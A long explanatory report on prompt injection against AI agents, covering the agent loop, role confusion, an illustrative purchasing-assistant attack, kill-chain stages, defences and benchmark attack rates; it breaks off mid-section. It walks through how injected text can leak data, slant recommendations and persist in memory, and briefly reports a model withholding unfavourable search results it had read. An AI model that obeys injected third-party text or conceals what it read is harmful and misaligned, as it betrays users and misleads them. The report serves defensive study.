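# Prompt injection in agent workflows: how injected instructions leak data, change decisions and persist in memory, and which designs contain them

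## How an agent comes to treat someone else's text as an instruction

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker writes instructions into text that the software will give the model to process, such as a web page to summarise or an email to answer, and the model follows them. People have known of the weakness since 2022. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it was very possible that no defence would ever remove it completely.

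When language models only produced text, an injected instruction usually resulted in an embarrassing reply. It can do more harm in an agent, which is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads the text it is given, chooses an action such as searching a mailbox or running a command, reads the result, and chooses again. If the model follows instructions in a stranger's text, the program may send, pay for or delete things on the stranger's behalf.

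### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the cycle runs in Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI. Other agents follow much the same steps, though the details differ.

1. The program assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will read at this step. In Codex it includes a system message, descriptions of the available tools, the developer's instructions, some notes on the working environment and the user's request. Messages carry a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant.
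2. The context becomes a sequence of tokens, which are integers that each stand for a piece of text. The model produces new tokens in response, and software turns them back into text.
3. That text is either a final reply to the user or a request to call a tool.
4. If it is a tool request, the program runs the tool and adds the output to the context.
5. The model reads the longer context and produces its next response. The cycle repeats until the model replies without asking for a tool. One request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls.

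Outside text comes in at step four. In Bolin's example, the model outputs a command to read a project's README file. The program runs the command and adds the file's contents to the next prompt, so whoever wrote the README has written part of that prompt.

The text also stays in the prompt. Codex begins each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one so that the server can reuse earlier computation, and the history carries over when the user sends another message. A sentence that enters on the third tool call is normally still there on the fortieth. When the context grows past a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which may or may not include the sentence.

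### One sequence of tokens

The model receives role markers in the same stream as everything else, so the roles don't enforce a boundary between instructions and other text. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts that began in 2022, traces the problem to the conversion of text into integers. A developer can put quotation marks or special delimiters around untrusted text, but these become integers too, and the model generates a plausible continuation of the whole list. David C likewise says that a language model only predicts the next token and that there is no "data" or "instruction" inside it.

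Model developers try to teach models which text to treat as instructions. OpenAI assigns each instruction an authority level under what it calls a chain of command, and tells its models to respect the ranking. It also trains models on tasks where instructions from sources with different levels of trust conflict, and reports that this makes them more robust to injections in tool outputs. This training makes a model more likely to respect the ranking, but no mechanism inside the model prevents text from an untrusted source from acting as an instruction.

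To test how well models learn to distinguish roles, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its reply, and tool output) and trained the probes to tell the roles apart. Because only the markers differed, the probes could learn only how the markers affect the activations.

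The researchers then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with published weights. With the correct markers in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With every marker removed, the average was 83%. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user markers, labelling all of it as user text, the reasoning passages still scored 85% as reasoning and just 2% as user text. In three of the models they examined, user-style text inside tool markers, as when an agent reads a hostile web page, scored between 79% and 88% as user text. The internal signal for who is speaking followed the style of the text much more closely than its label.

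This signal also correlated with how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate was 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where they measured the most. This correlation could have another cause, so a second test in the paper is stronger evidence. Ye and colleagues took injected text that imitated the model's own reasoning and had another model reword it, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

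Models usually don't obey a plain injected command. In the same paper, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to upload a file of secrets. It uploaded the file in 26% of attempts with gpt-oss-20b and in 0–2% with every other model tested. But models recognise injected commands by judgement, using cues that the author of the web page partly controls.

### From direct to indirect injection

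In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, instructed to translate a passage, obeyed a command inside the passage instead. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. The security company Preamble had reported the flaw to OpenAI that May as "command injection", and a Twitter user had used the phrase "prompt injection", also in May. The attack worked because developers built applications on GPT-3 by adding the user's text to the end of a fixed prompt. Within days a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and users soon made it say whatever they liked.

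These were direct injections, in which the attacker is the person using the application and enters text that overrides the developer's instructions. They are a nuisance for the developer, and sometimes expensive, but the user is not the victim.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, dropped the assumption that the attacker is the user. Applications had begun to retrieve web pages and documents, so a third party could plant an instruction in content that the model would later read while working for someone else. This is called indirect prompt injection. The instruction might be on a web page that a search returns, in a code repository, or in an email sent to an assistant that reads mail. The researchers tested the attack on Bing Chat, which could then run in a sidebar of Microsoft's browser and read the page the user had open. Instructions on the page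 took effect even when the user couldn't see them.

An attacker doesn't need access to the application. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it. The recruiter has done nothing unusual and may never see the line.

An injection does not require an attacker. Willison describes a developer who was testing a question-answering system on the documentation for one of Willison's own software projects. When asked about the meaning of life, the system replied as a witty gerbil. Its search had found nothing relevant, so it retrieved the closest match, a set of release notes. To document a feature, the notes included an example command that told a model to play a gerbil.

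### Why jailbreaking is a different problem

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its safety training or filters should prevent. Like prompt injection, it works through cleverly chosen text, and people often use the terms interchangeably, but the two involve different parties.

| | Who writes the text | Who is typically harmed | What the text subverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user | The developer or operator | The application's instructions |
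| Indirect injection | A third party | The user, and others whose data the agent can reach | The task the user set |
| Jailbreaking | The user | The developer's reputation, or people the output helps to hurt | The model's own safety rules |

Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has combined trusted text with untrusted text. This distinction matters in practice because a filter trained to recognise jailbreaks looks for forbidden subjects, and an injected request can contain none. For example, a request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address is an attack only if someone other than the user wrote it.

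Not everyone distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection. Pillar Security, a company that sells AI security products, points out that two standard references, the 2025 OWASP list of risks for language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. OpenAI traces requests for disallowed content, attempts to extract private information and injections in online data to one root cause, the model following the wrong instruction. That seems fair as an account of what happens inside the model. The two problems also overlap in practice, since many chat applications put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them. But defences against jailbreaking guard against the user, while an agent that reads its user's mail has to protect the user from anyone who can send an email.

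### A purchasing assistant and one bad document

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) dates the first direct injections to 2022 and the first attacks on multi-agent systems to 2025. It attributes the change mainly to deployment, as developers gave models access to outside data, then tools, then the ability to carry out operations.

A company runs a purchasing assistant. An employee asks it to compare three suppliers' quotes for the same goods and recommend one. The quotes are 9,200, 9,800 and 10,400. The assistant can read the emails that suppliers send, and it keeps notes in a memory that it consults in later sessions. It asks a second agent to send messages for it, and it can schedule payments. One of the two more expensive suppliers has sent a document that contains its prices and an instruction meant for any AI system that reads the document.

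The assistant opens the email and the program adds the document to the context. The model now reads the company's system prompt, the employee's request, the three quotes and the supplier's instruction as one sequence. Suppose it takes the instruction for part of its job. How bad this can get, as Willison says of injection in general, depends entirely on what the application can do. From the context, the supplier's text, or its influence, could pass to any of these places:

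- The later steps of the same session. The text remains in the context while the assistant reads the other quotes and writes its comparison, and it may survive in the summary if the session runs long enough for the program to compress the history.
- The choice of the next tool call. The model might search the mailbox for something the employee never asked about, and the results would join the context as well.
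- The recommendation. The employee could receive a tidy comparison that leaves out the 9,200 quote or finds a reason to distrust it. Greshake and colleagues listed slanted and selective summaries among the threats in 2023, and noted that a confident tone makes users less likely to check.
- The notes in memory. A later session about a different purchase could then start from something the supplier wrote.
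- The second agent. It receives a request from the purchasing assistant, and unless the request records where its contents came from, the supplier's words arrive looking like a colleague's.
- The outgoing messages. These could carry the rival quotes, or anything else in the context, to someone outside the company. They could also carry the instruction itself to other people's assistants, which is how Greshake and colleagues expected injected text to spread by email like a computer worm.
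- The payment. The payee, the amount and the date are all values that the model fills in.
- The approval request, if the company requires an employee to sign off on payments. The same model may write the description that the employee reads before agreeing.

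## Two levels of the problem: the text and the system around it

How much damage the supplier's document does depends on whether the model follows the injected instructions and on what the model's output can reach. Content-level questions are about the text and the model's response to it, such as whether different wording would have worked or whether a better-trained model would have ignored it. Architecture-level questions are about which tools, data, memory and other agents the output can reach once the text has influenced the model. For example, can the assistant send email, and to whom?

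The two levels help sort causes and defences, but they are not a standard taxonomy, and researchers divide the subject in several other ways.

To find which level a harm belongs to, one can keep the injected text and the model's response the same and change only the tools and permissions. If the harm changes, it is an architecture-level harm, and whoever sets the permissions can limit it without improving the model.

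### The purchasing assistant with and without email

Suppose the supplier's document contains an instruction to send the rival quotes, and the model responds by requesting that the second agent email them to an outside address. In one version of the system, the second agent is allowed to email any address, and the supplier learns that a competitor bid 9,200. In the other version, the company has removed outbound email. The model produces the same request, but the program has no tool to run, so it returns an error and the quotes stay inside the company. The instruction worked equally well on the model both times, and the leak depended on whether the system could send outbound email, so it is an architecture-level harm.

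Suppose the document also tells the model to leave the 9,200 quote out of its comparison. The employee sees two suppliers, picks the one at 9,800 and overpays by 600. Removing email would not prevent this, and neither would removing the payment tool if the employee places the order by hand. This is a content-level harm, but it came from the same document as the leak, so the test has to be applied to each harm rather than to the attack as a whole.

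The effects of the text and the system are hard to separate in a live agent because the model's context includes descriptions of its tools. Removing a tool changes what the model reads, which may change how it responds. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested one model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, in two scaffolds, the programs that run the agent's loop. Attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw and 48.6% of the time in Nanobot. In Nanobot, injections that arrived by email worked more often (62.5%) than injections in skill files (50.0%), which are instructions the agent loads to learn a task. In OpenClaw, injections in skill files worked more often than those in email. The system around the model clearly matters, but these figures don't separate changes in the model's behavior from changes in what its output could reach. A cleaner experiment would record the model's output once and replay it with different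 permissions.

### Other ways to divide the subject

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by where they operate. Model-level defences train the model to resist injections or check its internal activations for signs of attack. Text-level defences work on the model's inputs and outputs, for example by strengthening the prompt or monitoring for odd strings. System-level defences treat the agent as a complete computing system and check its tool calls and data access. Model-level and text-level defences address the content level. System-level defences mostly address the architecture, but some ask a language model to judge whether an action is acceptable, and an attacker can try to influence that model too.

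Another common way to divide attacks is by what they change in the agent's work. *AgentSys* (2026) distinguishes control-flow manipulation, which changes the tools the agent uses, from data-flow manipulation, which changes the values that go into them. An attack that makes the purchasing assistant search a mailbox for something nobody asked about changes its control flow, while one that makes it send the expected payment to the wrong bank account changes its data flow. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares control-flow hijacking to running arbitrary code on someone's computer. It compares manipulating the outcome of an unchanged task to altering a value inside a program that otherwise runs as written. *SPA* (2026) points out that a data-flow attack doesn't need an instruction, since a planted account number can be enough.

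This division is independent of the two levels, but it affects which limits will work. Removing tools that the task doesn't need can stop a control-flow attack. *AttriGuard* (2026) notes that this doesn't help when the attack and the task use the same tools. A payment assistant, for example, can't do its job without the ability to make payments.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies each injected instruction together with the user's task and the system, because the wording alone doesn't determine what the instruction is. Its nine dimensions include whether the system trusts the source, whether the user can see the injected text and whether the attack aims to change what the agent remembers. In one example, a document tells the reader to send the completed report to an address. That sentence is just content to summarise if the user asked for a summary,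 but it is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

To follow an attack from entry to effect, it helps to break it into stages. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, describe seven, adapting a model that security analysts use for other intrusions. Each stage needs something from the model or from the system around it:

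| Stage | What happens | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Injected text enters the context | The agent reads outside content |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or instructions forbid | The model's resistance fails |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out what data and tools are available | Access to look around |
| Persistence | The text gets into memory or a document store | Storage that the agent reads again later |
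| Command and control | The attacker sends further instructions | A continuing channel from outside |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other applications, agents or people | Connections to them |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the data, the payment or whatever else they wanted | A tool or other route that can deliver it |

Attackers can skip or combine stages, and Brodt and colleagues offer the chain as an aid to thinking, not a rigid taxonomy. An attack on the purchasing assistant needs no jailbreak, so it might go almost straight from initial access to its objective. But the system's builder controls much of what the attack needs from reconnaissance onwards.

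### Why SQL injection had a cure

Engineers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL injection. It worked because early web developers often pasted a visitor's text into a command written in SQL, a database language, before the database parsed the command.

Parameterised queries fixed this by changing the order of events:

1. The developer sends the database a query with a placeholder where the visitor's text will go.
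2. The database parses the query, which settles its structure.
3. The visitor's text arrives separately, and the database inserts it as a value.

The database has finished parsing by the time the text arrives, so nothing in the text can become a command, and the database doesn't have to recognise an attack. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) find that structural defenses also succeeded where detection failed against other vulnerabilities. For example, non-executable memory helped against buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into the part of memory that controls a program.

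Language models have no equivalent of step two. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser distinguish commands from values, but the same English sentence can be a command or a piece of information. Reliable labels on outside text would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because no rule of grammar separates the influence the user wants that text to have from the influence they don't. A database can store a customer's name without interpreting it, but an assistant comparing quotes has to interpret them and let them affect its answer. Sometimes the user even wants outside text to trigger an action. In an example from Narisetty and colleagues, the agent reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds it to the calendar.

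David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a complete fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with authority that someone with less authority tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary one, but if a language model remains confusable whatever they do, they should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After opening the supplier's email, the purchasing assistant could do only what the supplier may do, so it couldn't schedule payments.

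### The argument for limits outside the model

Narisetty and colleagues write that injection in an agent with tools "is an authorization problem, not a content problem". On this view, the thing to establish about a payment is whether someone entitled to approve it has done so. Whether malicious text prompted the request matters much less. The argument runs as follows:

1. Models have no dependable boundary between instructions and data.
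2. Learned filters can fail.
3. Serious harm needs an action.
4. So a firm bound on harm has to come from something outside the model.

The evidence for the missing boundary is good. The probes that Ye and colleagues trained showed that models inferred who was speaking more from style than from role markers. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant and Lohani, 2026) gives a mathematical version. It considers an ideal observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a passage and has to guess whether the passage came from a trusted source. The observer's lowest possible error rate depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of trusted and untrusted representations, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error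 rate is (1 − TV)/2, which is zero only if there is no overlap.

This result rules out a guarantee for models that process both kinds of text through shared representations with no enforced separation. It doesn't show that the error is large, and Pant and Lohani say some defences may still work better than others. The result wouldn't apply to a model with an enforced separation, though that model would still need a way to determine how far outside text should influence its work.

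The best-known kind of proof about filters has a narrow scope. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) shows that a wrapper that rewrites prompts before they reach the model can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. On a gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, every prompt on the safe side passes unchanged. Because the rewriting has no sudden jumps, a prompt exactly on the boundary must also pass unchanged, and under a further smoothness condition the wrapper can do little about prompts close to it. But a filter that blocks suspicious text outright does make a sudden jump, and the theorem excludes systems that reject inputs, as well as output filters, human review and changes to the model's training.

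The practical evidence is stronger. Narisetty and colleagues recount how researchers tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences of this general kind and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks. Many of these attacks now resemble the manipulation con artists use on people, and OpenAI compares spotting them to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company had already written in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

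A filter that stops most attempts may also give little protection against someone who can keep trying. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reversed the two-level test by keeping the tools fixed and changing the model's behaviour. It measured how often a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced a tool call that an attacker had planted in a document. The rate was 50% for one style of attack and 4% for another. In a simulation of a whole agent based on these rates, adding a warning to the prompt reduced the attacker's chance of success within ten attempts from 99.8% to 99.5%. With a set of detectors, the chance was 86.5%, but that figure depended on an assumption about how well the detectors work, and an earlier assumption had given 99.8%. The model is tiny by current standards, so the measured rates are weak evidence about leading models, but the effect of repetition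 applies to any defence with a real chance of failing on each new attempt.

The premise most open to dispute is that serious harm needs an action. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly states it bluntly: "the injection isn't the breach; the action is". OpenAI says an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

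For this to hold, "action" has to include more than the agent's tool calls. Chang and colleagues describe a command-line application in which a model answered questions about a spreadsheet. An instruction in one cell led the model to include data from other rows in its reply, in a form that the macOS Terminal program interpreted as a control sequence. When Terminal displayed the reply, it sent out a network request containing the data, even though the model had called no tool. A list of what an agent can do therefore has to include what other software does with its output.

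If all three premises hold, they establish the conclusion about a firm bound on harm, but they don't show that outside checks always prevent more harm than training does. The O'Reilly article describes a procurement agent that can pay only registered vendors, can't approve an invoice above $50,000 and needs a person's approval above $10,000. If an injection leads the model to propose a $1.2 million payment, ordinary code rejects it, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

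If the same limits applied to the purchasing assistant, and the supplier quoting $9,800 were a registered vendor, a payment to it would go through without anyone reviewing it. The rule would cap the possible loss on that payment, but it wouldn't help the company choose the cheaper supplier. Rules can also go out of date. In 2025, researchers at the security company Noma showed that an injection could make Salesforce's Agentforce send customer data to a domain on its list of trusted destinations. The domain's registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

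Xiang and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that nobody can write all the rules for open-ended work in advance. For example, no one can predict which files a coding agent will need to read or change while looking for a bug. They argue that agents often have to revise their plans and permissions as they work, and that some of the resulting security decisions are too complicated for fixed rules. They propose letting a model make those decisions while tightly restricting what it reads and what it may decide. A person should handle inherently ambiguous cases, such as whether to install a package that a web page recommends.

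That seems right, and it narrows the conclusion. A model can make some of the decisions if something it can't change limits the consequences of its mistakes. It is less certain how well these limits withstand a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues found that one such system withstood the attacks in a small replication, but they used a weak model and only one style of adapted attack.

### When the harm is in the reply

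Some injections do harm only through what the agent tells someone. Chang and colleagues give the example of a $500 invoice that contains an instruction to report the total as $50. If the agent obeys, the user gets the summary they asked for, but with the wrong total. The agent calls no unexpected tool, so a check on its actions finds nothing to block. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that such checks don't prevent this kind of harm, and expect the gap to grow as people rely on more text from agents.

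One reply is to count the summary as an action too, as Chang and colleagues do in their classification. This works if there is something definite to check. Ordinary software could compare the reported total with the amount on the invoice, or show the employee all three suppliers' prices next to the assistant's recommendation. But if the assistant writes that the cheapest supplier seems unreliable, a checker would have to read and weigh the same documents to judge that claim, which brings back the original problem. The O'Reilly article acknowledges that some judgements don't fit a fixed format, and for those it relies on human review and on keeping the consequences reversible.

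The company loses no money until the employee acts on the bad advice. It can limit that step too, for instance by requiring a second signature on large orders, but the second signer may be reading the same summary. Limits outside the model can restrict what the agent does, but they protect much less against what it leads people to believe. The model's own resistance to injected instructions and the reader's access to the original documents therefore still matter.

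### A forged click with no injected text

A case from July 2026 is at the opposite extreme. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension lets its Claude models work in a user's browser, where they may have access to the user's accounts. That spring, the security company LayerX had shown that another extension could send instructions to Claude for Chrome, a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. Anthropic responded in May by restricting outside callers to nine built-in tasks with fixed prompts. Three of these tasks involve reading the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar.

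The Hacker News (2026) reported that a gap remained. Claude for Chrome starts one of these tasks when the user clicks a particular element on Anthropic's website, but it didn't check that the click came from a person, so another extension with access to the page could forge it. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated its severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode, where the user still has to approve the task, and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode, where the task runs silently.

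This case is close to a naturally occurring version of the two-level test, because the prompt is the same in both modes and the severity changes when only the permission differs. Changing the model doesn't help, since Manifold reproduced the flaw with three Anthropic models, Opus, Sonnet and Fable. A filter looking for malicious text would find none, because Anthropic wrote the prompt.

Manifold still classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection because the attacker triggers a prompt. That stretches the term, since the attacker supplies no text and instead forges the user's authorization. Treating injection as an authorization problem covers this case easily, but it also covers failures that have little to do with language models.

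The difference affects the remedy. Nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore every injected instruction, but according to Manifold, one line of code would make the extension reject forged clicks. Anthropic closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, and it had not released a fix by 14 July. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) described related research by Forever Security, which showed that a malicious extension could take over AI features in five browser products, including Claude in Chrome, by inserting its own code into the web page that each assistant trusted. These were demonstrations, and each required the victim to already be running the attacker's extension.

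## How far a model's own resistance goes

Rejecting forged clicks would not stop an instruction in a supplier's document from slanting the assistant's comparison of quotes. The employee depends on the model to ignore that instruction. Developers try to make this more likely by training the model to rank instructions by source, marking outside text so the model can recognise it, and running classifiers that look for injected instructions. Leading models now resist far more attacks than they did in 2025, but measured attack success rates still vary greatly with the attacker's skill and the number of attempts.

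### Training, marking and screening

Training-based defences, such as OpenAI's chain of command, depend on the model learning a habit and keeping to it. Research systems such as StruQ and SecAlign, which *AgentSys* summarises, split each training example into one slot for the user's instruction and another for data. The model learns to follow instructions in the first slot and ignore any in the second. The employee's request would go in the first slot and the supplier's document in the second, but training doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in a document unlike those it was trained on. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of the instruction hierarchy on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, in which existing attacks that weren't tailored to the defence succeeded 68% and 75% of the time on two benchmarks.

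A model that learns to disregard suspicious text may also stop telling the user that the text is there. While testing early versions of Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated settings, Anthropic found two cases in which the model withheld something it had read. In one, it misreported fictional search results that were unfavourable to Anthropic's safety work. In the other, it didn't mention a fictional note from a previous copy of the model. Anthropic believes the best explanation is a side effect of its measures against prompt injection.

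Marking changes the text the model reads rather than the model itself. The program adds delimiters or special markers to outside text, or encodes it differently, a technique called spotlighting. Google does this in Gemini with untrusted data such as emails, according to The Hacker News (2025). Marking works only if the program knows which text came from outside and the model gives the marks enough weight. A program can easily tell that a supplier's email is outside text, but if an employee copies a paragraph from that email into their own request, the program will label it as the employee's. It is also doubtful that the model will give the marks enough weight, since role markers had little influence compared with writing style in the probe experiments by Ye and colleagues.

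Screening relies on injected instructions looking different from legitimate text. Google runs classifiers over the content that Gemini processes, and Anthropic uses probes to inspect the result of a tool call before the model acts on it. Developers can add a screen to any model without retraining it. However, a screen can also remove text the user needs, because ordinary business mail is full of requests. For example, a quote that asks the buyer to confirm by Friday contains a third-party instruction that the assistant should pass on to the user.

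Detectors can look better in testing than they are. Narisetty and colleagues report that Attention Tracker separated injected from clean text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks on another.

### What an attack success rate measures

Many of the published results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's working environment. It has 97 user tasks, in settings such as email, banking and travel booking, and a fixed set of injected instructions. Each test pairs a task with an injection, which the agent encounters in a tool's output. The attack success rate is the share of these pairs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. An attack that only makes the agent fail at the user's task doesn't count as a success, so researchers report the share of user tasks completed separately.

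Attack success rates depend on the combination of model, tasks and attacks tested. With no defence in place, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 25.8% of the time against the small open model that Narisetty and colleagues used, and 39.9% of the time in earlier work with another model. Success also depends on where the injection appears. *AgentSys* found that, when undefended agents performed tasks requiring four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time if the injected text arrived with the first tool result, 15.4% with the second and 5.9% with the third. The paper attributes the higher success rate of earlier injections to the model rereading the text before each later decision. On tasks with three calls, though, the rates for the first two positions were much closer (40.3% and 35.0%).

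AgentDojo also tests every defence with the same injections, whereas a real attacker can study the defence first. In 2025, researchers used tailored attacks to overcome twelve defences. Narisetty and colleagues note that most of these had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, because those evaluations measured resistance to a known list of attacks. Most published scores for enforcement outside the model have the same limitation.

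### What the developers report

Public competitions provide attacks that people wrote against current models. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan has since used its competitions to build a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that worked on several models. The attacker's aims include stealing private data, destroying data and making payments.

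In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, 0.7% within ten attempts and 1.0% within fifteen. For Fable 5, the previous version, the figures were 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5%. The strongest model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. (Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed in November.)

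These are good results against attacks written for other models. Gray Swan found that models usually do worse if they were targets in the competitions, because participants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore left such models out of the comparison. The benchmark also changes over time. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported an attack success rate within fifteen attempts of 2.0% for that model and 2.8% for Fable 5. By September, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results, Anthropic reported 4.8% and 6.5% for the same models. The September tests also sent some requests to older models, but Anthropic found that this made no appreciable difference on this benchmark.

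Anthropic ran several other tests on Fable 5.1. For coding and computer use (operating a screen as a person would), Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through repeated trials. The browser test reused attacks that had worked against an older model, Opus 4.7. The added safeguards were the probes and, in the browser test, also a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

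| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Both figures with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

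The two coding rows use the same forty scenarios, and Gray Swan changed only the attacker, which it trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The effect was even larger on Opus 5, whose attack success rate with extended reasoning rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used to score it. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and each failed attempt gives someone another chance to notice them. Still, the earlier figure greatly understated how vulnerable Opus 5 is to a well-prepared attacker.

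The coding figures for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a classifier for cybersecurity content blocks a request. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests, so the remaining ones aren't a fair sample. The combined figure is the relevant one for users, because an attacker can succeed through either model.

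OpenAI measured direct and indirect injection separately for GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the Sol version. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These are averages over individual attempts in OpenAI's own test environments. They can't be compared with Anthropic's percentages, which come from different attackers and scenarios.

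Google DeepMind has tested Gemini with automated attackers since at least 2025. That year it published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, which covers attempts to extract private data from models with and without defences. According to the software vendor Future AGI, Google reported an improvement on the Gray Swan benchmark for Gemini 4 Argon. Future AGI still advises developers to treat retrieved text as untrusted, whichever model they use.

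To compare developers fairly, every model would have to be tested against the same attacker under the same conditions. Salbego (2026) describes a method of this kind in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, based on a study of 14 models. It uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time.

### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

Prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, succeeded more often as attackers made more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred.

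The three figures come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of agents using tools. Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to the Shade coding test, but Anthropic's system card reports much lower rates for that test with extended reasoning, at 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200. The tool-use benchmark also includes direct injections and jailbreaks, so the figures may not describe indirect injection alone.

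Suppose every attempt had the same chance of success, *p*, whatever had happened before. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would then be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.047:

- Ten attempts: 1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 0.38, or 38%. The reported figure is 33.6%.
- A hundred attempts: 1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 0.99, or 99%. The reported figure is 63.0%.

So the attempts can't all have had the same independent chance of succeeding, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, so later attempts increasingly target scenarios where many attempts have already failed.

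The success rates fit well with a simple model in which 63% of scenarios are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success on each attempt, and the other 37% always resist. This gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 34.1% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Three data points can't rule out other explanations, but whatever the explanation, more than a third of the scenarios withstood a hundred attempts.

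The attacks in that benchmark failed in those scenarios, but a better attacker might succeed. With Fable 5.1, the stronger version of Shade succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 coding scenarios, up from 31.

A filter also helps less when the attacker can try repeatedly. In the stronger coding test, Anthropic's probes cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. That is a large improvement against an attacker who gets one try, such as a supplier who sends a single document. Over 200 tries, however, the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36, and this comparison is the relevant one for a supplier who can send a revised quote every day and watch what happens.

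### What a low rate is worth

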